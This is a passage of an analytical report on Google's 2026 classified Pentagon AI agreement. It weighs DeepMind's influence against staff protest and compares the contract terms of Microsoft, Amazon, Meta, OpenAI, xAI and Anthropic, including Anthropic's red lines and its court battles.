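Google could also argue that refusing was dangerous for the company. The government had just shown with Anthropic that it would punish a supplier that insisted on limits. Turner had warned Google's lawyers that if the threat against Anthropic stood, officials could threaten Google the same way. He meant this as a reason to support Anthropic in court, but it is an equally good reason for Google to sign the contract.

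Hassabis came closest to defending the contract at a staff meeting in January, three months before the signing, when he said he was comfortable with Google's position. His examples were again cybersecurity and biosecurity. The remark does not show what he thought of a contract that also allows the selection of targets. At the same meeting, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice president for global affairs, said the company was "leaning more" into national security work, TechSpot reported from a Business Insider account.

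### The drone swarm contest and the Pentagon's doubts

Google did turn down one weapons project that winter. It had entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. Google was among the successful applicants, but on 11 February 2026 it told the government it was withdrawing. Records seen by Bloomberg News show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to UAS Vision's reprint of the Bloomberg story, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed.

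Google's withdrawal from the contest is the best evidence that it still had limits after it dropped the weapons pledge. The contest directly concerned weapons, as its later stages included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Google withdrew before the dispute over Anthropic peaked and before Google staff had petitioned Dean. It did not publicize the withdrawal, so it was not seeking praise. Google's review may even have been stricter than Anthropic's red lines, since Anthropic applied for the contest and judged that its entry did not cross them.

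But the review may not have caused the withdrawal. Google's spokesperson did not address questions about the review and said the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective. Nobody has reported who carried out the review or whether Google DeepMind took part. Turner welcomes the withdrawal but doubts that such a review can help with the classified agreement. Reviewers could object to the drone contest because the Pentagon had described what it wanted, but under "any lawful use" terms nobody has to describe the next project to them.

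The 2018 revolt also still affected how the Pentagon saw Google. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner reproduces, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the protests. A former official said the employees' signatures on the Anthropic brief had added to concern that Google might "bow out again". Turner, who recruited eight of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind and introduced Dean to the brief, thinks he contributed to the hesitation.

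Protest had therefore left a large customer with some distrust of Google eight years later, even after the pledge itself was gone. That distrust could have slowed the deal, but it could also have made the terms worse. A supplier known for backing out has a particular reason to accept a contract that gives it no veto, because accepting shows the customer that it won't back out again. No source reports that Google reasoned this way.

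### Staff leverage in 2018 and 2026

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nearly 4,000 by mid-May | More than 600 on the letter to Pichai, later about 1,000 |
| Resignations | About a dozen by mid-May | At least four by late October |
| Timing of the main protest | After Google signed, while renewal was still open | Before Google signed |
| Value of the contract | $15 million over 18 months | Amendment to a contract worth up to $200 million |
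| Result | Google let the contract lapse and made the 2018 pledge | The agreement stands |

The protesters of 2026 had the one advantage of knowing about the negotiations before Google had committed. But there were far fewer of them, and they reasonably feared retaliation after the firings over Project Nimbus. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers altogether. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

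Steinhorn argues that Google DeepMind's staff still have a lot of leverage because their skills are scarce and the laboratory has not laid anyone off for years. Liguori likewise argued that strikes would give staff leverage, since models such as Gemini need continuous human maintenance. Events in June support the claim about scarcity. In one week Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic. Nolan reported that the company was offering some staff large bonuses to stay.

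But employees attributed those departures to rivals' money and frustration at falling behind, not to the Pentagon. Google evidently still fears losing its best researchers, but in 2026 it did not face a group of them who would leave together over this contract, or even one researcher as important as Dean who would leave over it. Turner tried to arrange that, and he does not believe Dean ever threatened to go.

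Giving in to staff had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it risked some future business and the goodwill of one customer, while in 2026 it risked a designation that could drive away other customers too. A protest as large as the one over Maven might therefore have failed in 2026, so comparing the two years is a poor way to measure how much weaker the staff had become.

After she left, Liguori published an employment contract that bars researchers from ever criticising DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses. Amending them would let staff speak more freely about military customers but would not give them a say in choosing those customers.

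### The leadership change in August

On 5 August Hassabis handed the running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, who became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis, now the unit's chairman, still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He told staff he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture", Axios reported.

Dean left the same day with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company in which Google is investing. He told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which gave it more room to pursue scientific discoveries.

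Neither man gave the Pentagon agreement as a reason. Reporters mentioned delayed models, departing researchers and anger over military work in their coverage, but that does not show what caused the changes. Google's investment in Dean's company makes it less likely that he left in protest.

The changes do matter for Turner's framework, which gave Google's chief scientist the job of appointing the review body. If Google had adopted the framework in April, the person Turner had in mind for that job would have been gone by August. Turner had tried to reduce how much trust his framework required, but it would still have depended on a successor who cared about it.

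### The three readings after the contract

The contract is evidence against the view that Hassabis kept his influence and merely changed his mind. In February 2025 he still said he did not think there should be lethal autonomous weapons. Fourteen months later Google signed a contract that discourages some of them without forbidding any. If he still held that opinion, he either did not press it or failed to get it into binding terms. Turner argues that having a say in Google's decisions should have produced more than this.

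Defenders of that view can point to the drone swarm contest. Google refused custom weapons work while offering governments its general models, which fits what Hassabis has said since 2025. He may also have helped obtain the sentence on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though it is weak. But no source connects him with either decision, and Google's cloud managers or lawyers could have made the same choices to protect the company.

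The terms are much closer to what one would expect if DeepMind's restrictions never bound Google. Walker comes close to saying that competitors set the standard when he refers to other major AI labs. However, the government's threats might have overcome a restriction that did bind Google in ordinary times, so the restriction's failure under threat does not prove that it never had any force.

The contract would also have the same terms if Google had overruled Hassabis. The comfort he expressed in January is evidence against that, though he was talking about cybersecurity and biosecurity. No objection from him has become public since he stepped down as chief executive, but he still works for Alphabet. Any colleagues who heard him object would also have had good reason to keep quiet if their contracts contained the clause that Liguori published. His silence and theirs are therefore only weak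 evidence that he agreed.

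## Companies without DeepMind as a comparison

Google owned DeepMind throughout these events, so its history cannot show what it would have done without the laboratory. Other technology companies faced similar choices at about the same time and offer a rough comparison. If a company without DeepMind made the same choice as Google under similar pressure, then Google probably did not need DeepMind to make it. A different choice is weaker evidence of DeepMind's influence, because the company's customers, managers and staff also differed from Google's.

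There are only six companies to compare: Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. They also watch one another, so a run of similar contracts may reflect one company's decision that others copied. Walker, for example, defended Google's 2026 contract partly by pointing to other laboratories. DeepMind also influenced at least one of the six. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they were worried about Google controlling the leading AI laboratory.

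### Microsoft and Amazon in 2018 and 2019

Microsoft is the closest match for Google in 2018. In January of that year it published six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They resemble the seven objectives that Pichai published five months later, but Microsoft did not add a list of things it would refuse to build. Google's 2017 charter might have looked much like Microsoft's principles if nobody had protested.

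In October 2018 some Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI. Its president, Brad Smith, replied in a blog post that Microsoft would continue to supply the armed forces, and that employees who objected to a project could ask to move to another. In February 2019 a second group objected to a contract worth up to $480 million to adapt HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented-reality headset, for soldiers. They asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology, publish a policy to that effect and appoint an outside ethics board. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told CNN that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

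Amazon's employees were more concerned about the police. In June 2018 they asked Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, to stop selling the company's facial-recognition software, Rekognition, to law enforcement and to stop hosting Palantir, a data-analysis company that worked for the immigration authorities. Amazon did neither. That October, Bezos said the country would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in June 2020, during the national protests over George Floyd's killing, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. It could therefore refuse a government customer under enough pressure, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft adopted a weapons ban.

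DeepMind is one possible reason why Google did. Another is that Google's employee protest was much larger. Nearly 4,000 people signed the Maven petition, while the HoloLens letter gathered a few hundred signatures and an Amazon employee put the number for the Rekognition letter at 450. DeepMind's staff contributed to the unrest, but they numbered roughly a thousand at most, so they cannot account for most of the difference.

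Google also had less business at stake. The HoloLens contract was worth about 30 times as much as Maven, and Microsoft and Amazon were serious contenders for JEDI, whereas Google was not. Microsoft had sold software to the Pentagon for decades, so its managers were used to defending such work and many of its employees had joined knowing about it. Google's engineers had joined a company that did little military business and had the motto "Don't be evil."

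All these differences would favor the same outcome, so comparing two companies cannot show how much each difference mattered. The size of the revolt and how little there was to lose by giving in seem enough to explain the contrast, but DeepMind could also have contributed.

The comparison counts more heavily against the idea that Google would have renounced weapons merely to protect its image. Microsoft and Amazon also had famous brands and hostile headlines, and both decided that they could defend military work in public. We can add this evidence to the worked example used earlier to test the three explanations. We assume that the two companies' refusal to adopt a ban is half as likely if image or existing policy would have been enough for Google to adopt one as it is otherwise. The chance that the revolt mattered then rises from 65 to 78 per cent. The chance that DeepMind mattered rises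 from 26 to 31 per cent, but only because a rival explanation has become less likely.

### OpenAI and Meta in 2024

Until January 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prohibited "military and warfare" uses in the policy its customers had to accept. It then deleted that phrase but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. Meta had a similar ban for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. That month, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were all actively pursuing military uses. It also noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once said there were things he would "never do with the Department of Defense".

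OpenAI's old ban on military use suggests that a company can renounce military work without DeepMind or a staff revolt, since OpenAI had neither when it wrote the rule. But the ban cost OpenAI very little, because it was a young company with no defence contracts to lose. The ban also applied to OpenAI's users, whereas Google's pledge restricted what Google itself would design or deploy, and Google made it while it held a Pentagon contract.

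Google dropped its pledge 13 months after OpenAI changed its policy and three months after Meta did, which is relevant to whether DeepMind's presence prevented or only delayed the change at Google. By then, all three companies were competing to sell general-purpose models, and the American government was a large potential customer. This shared pressure explains the timing better than anything specific to Google.

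DeepMind may still have contributed to the 13-month delay. However, a company can edit a usage policy more quietly than principles that its chief executive has announced publicly, and Google may have preferred to wait until after the presidential election. Google also held out for less time than the date of the deletion suggests, because it was already selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces by August 2024.

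If DeepMind had prevented the change, Google's military business should have looked different from its rivals'. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. DW lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and a start-up called Reflection. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* gives the agreed purpose as "lawful operational use" and adds Oracle to the list, but neither outlet includes Anthropic.

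### Anthropic's two red lines

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The armed forces used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other tasks.

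Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

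Amodei gave different reasons for the two red lines. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal, and cited the government's warrantless purchases of personal data. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered them unreliable. He thought they "may prove critical" to national defence one day, but that today's models would endanger soldiers and civilians, and he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

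Anthropic therefore refused less than Google had in 2018. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine, which Google could hardly have helped build under its pledge. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was also provisional. Like the petitioners at Google that February, Anthropic left foreigners out of its limit on surveillance.

Anthropic could not enforce even these limits by technical means. According to Lin, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The two red lines were promises the Pentagon made by contract. Anthropic still refused to give them up when dropping them would have kept the Pentagon's business.

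Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which he could use to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei said the threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

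### The lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company challenged him in two courts, which have reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, without giving it a chance to respond first. Her main evidence was the government's own conduct. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo of 2 March, then emailed Amodei two days later that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond choosing another supplier.

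The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. It rejected the claim of retaliation.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in this case, argued more broadly that a company may decline the military's business but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His argument has some force, because an official conceded to Axios that the Pentagon would struggle to replace Claude quickly. But Anthropic had offered several times to help move the work to another supplier, so the Pentagon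 did not need the designation to escape a veto.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon has been switching to other suppliers without waiting for the court, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that it was close to finishing.

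### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two were also Anthropic's limits.

OpenAI's published contract wording is less firm. The Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes", and the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no such rule requires human control, the clause does not prohibit the models from directing these weapons. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the government could still change the policies on which the limits depend. OpenAI answers that the contract refers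 to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text supports this only in part, because it gives a date for the Pentagon directive on testing autonomous systems but not for the policies that decide when a human must be in control.

OpenAI has a better case on surveillance. On 2 March it added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers, the gap that worried Amodei most. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI also relies on technical limits, supplying the models only through the cloud and not on weapons or other devices in the field. It has its own security-cleared staff involved and, unlike Google, kept control of its safety filters.

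The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's deal still allows any use the government considers legal. It also describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that language in a draft, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The clause therefore shows that the Pentagon wanted such models, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed to provide them.

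Much less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official claimed in mid-February that one of Anthropic's three rivals had already agreed to "all lawful purposes". That rival was probably xAI, because Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described OpenAI and Google as undecided four days later. xAI has published no limits comparable to OpenAI's.

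According to the second Axios article, OpenAI was bidding in the drone swarm contest only to turn voice commands into digital instructions, and was staying out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection. If a company without DeepMind limited its own role in the contest, Google's withdrawal from it is weak evidence that DeepMind's founding conditions still had some effect.

### Whether ownership explains Anthropic's refusal

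Nobody outside Anthropic could order Amodei to sign. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the right to choose most of the board. Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic but do not control it. Hassabis was in a different position because Alphabet was DeepMind's only shareholder. If a cloud company had bought Anthropic in 2023 and promised to respect its red lines, the buyer's executives would have decided whether to keep that promise when Hegseth made his threat.

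Independence was probably necessary for the refusal, but it was not sufficient. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, with a nonprofit foundation that appoints its board, and it signed with the Pentagon. Musk controlled xAI and had signed the same 2018 statement against lethal autonomous weapons as DeepMind's founders, yet xAI apparently accepted the Pentagon's terms before any other company. A company's legal structure determines who decides, but those people must also want the limit enough to accept the losses it brings.

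Anthropic also had commercial reasons to refuse. It presents itself to customers and prospective employees as the careful AI company, and abandoning two published limits under threat would have damaged that reputation. The refusal has not ruined the company, and government lawyers told Lin that its valuation had risen since the dispute began, though she attributed that to her earlier order suspending the penalties. Anthropic estimated that restoring the penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company that cared only about money could have accepted the same terms as OpenAI and avoided that risk, so conviction very likely played a part.

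### The cases side by side

| Case | Staff protest | Leaders known for concern about AI's dangers | Who had the final say | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Nearly 4,000 signatures | At DeepMind | Google and Alphabet executives | Refused weapons work |
| Microsoft, 2018–19 | A few hundred signatures | No | Its own executives and board | Kept its military contracts, with no weapons ban |
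| Amazon, 2018–19 | About 450 signatures | No | Its own executives and board | No weapons ban; suspended police use of facial recognition in 2020 |
| Meta, 2024 | None reported | No | Mark Zuckerberg, through his voting shares | Opened Llama to US defence users |
| OpenAI, 2024–26 | Some staff backed Anthropic in court | Yes | A board appointed by a nonprofit | Dropped its military ban, then accepted "all lawful purposes" with some limits |
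| Google, 2025–26 | About 1,000 signatures | At Google DeepMind | Google and Alphabet executives | Dropped the pledge, then accepted "any lawful use" terms |
| xAI, 2026 | None reported | Yes, Musk | Musk | Apparently accepted "all lawful purposes" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None reported | Yes | Its own board, most of it chosen by a trust | Refused, and lost its Pentagon work |

OpenAI and xAI show that concerned founders do not reliably keep a company out of military work. This weakens the assumption that Google would have kept its pledge if Hassabis had held more power. He might have used that power as Altman and Musk used theirs, especially given what he has said since 2025 about helping democracies.

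The table is also evidence against protest as a sufficient explanation. Protest failed at Microsoft and Amazon, and then at Google in 2026. It worked at Google in 2018, when it was at its largest and the contract was small. Anthropic's leaders already wanted the limits, so staff did not need to force them to act.

The comparison suggests that DeepMind's influence explains little of what Google did in 2025 and 2026. Google changed its rules within about a year of OpenAI and Meta, and then signed much the same kind of contract as its competitors. If DeepMind's influence had still been strong, Google should have been an exception, but only Anthropic was.

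The 2018 pledge is harder to explain. Of the three large companies, only Google renounced weapons and only Google owned DeepMind, but Google also had by far the biggest employee protest. Separating DeepMind's influence from the effect of the protest would require a company with a protest of that size, a contract as small as Maven and no DeepMind, and none existed in 2018.
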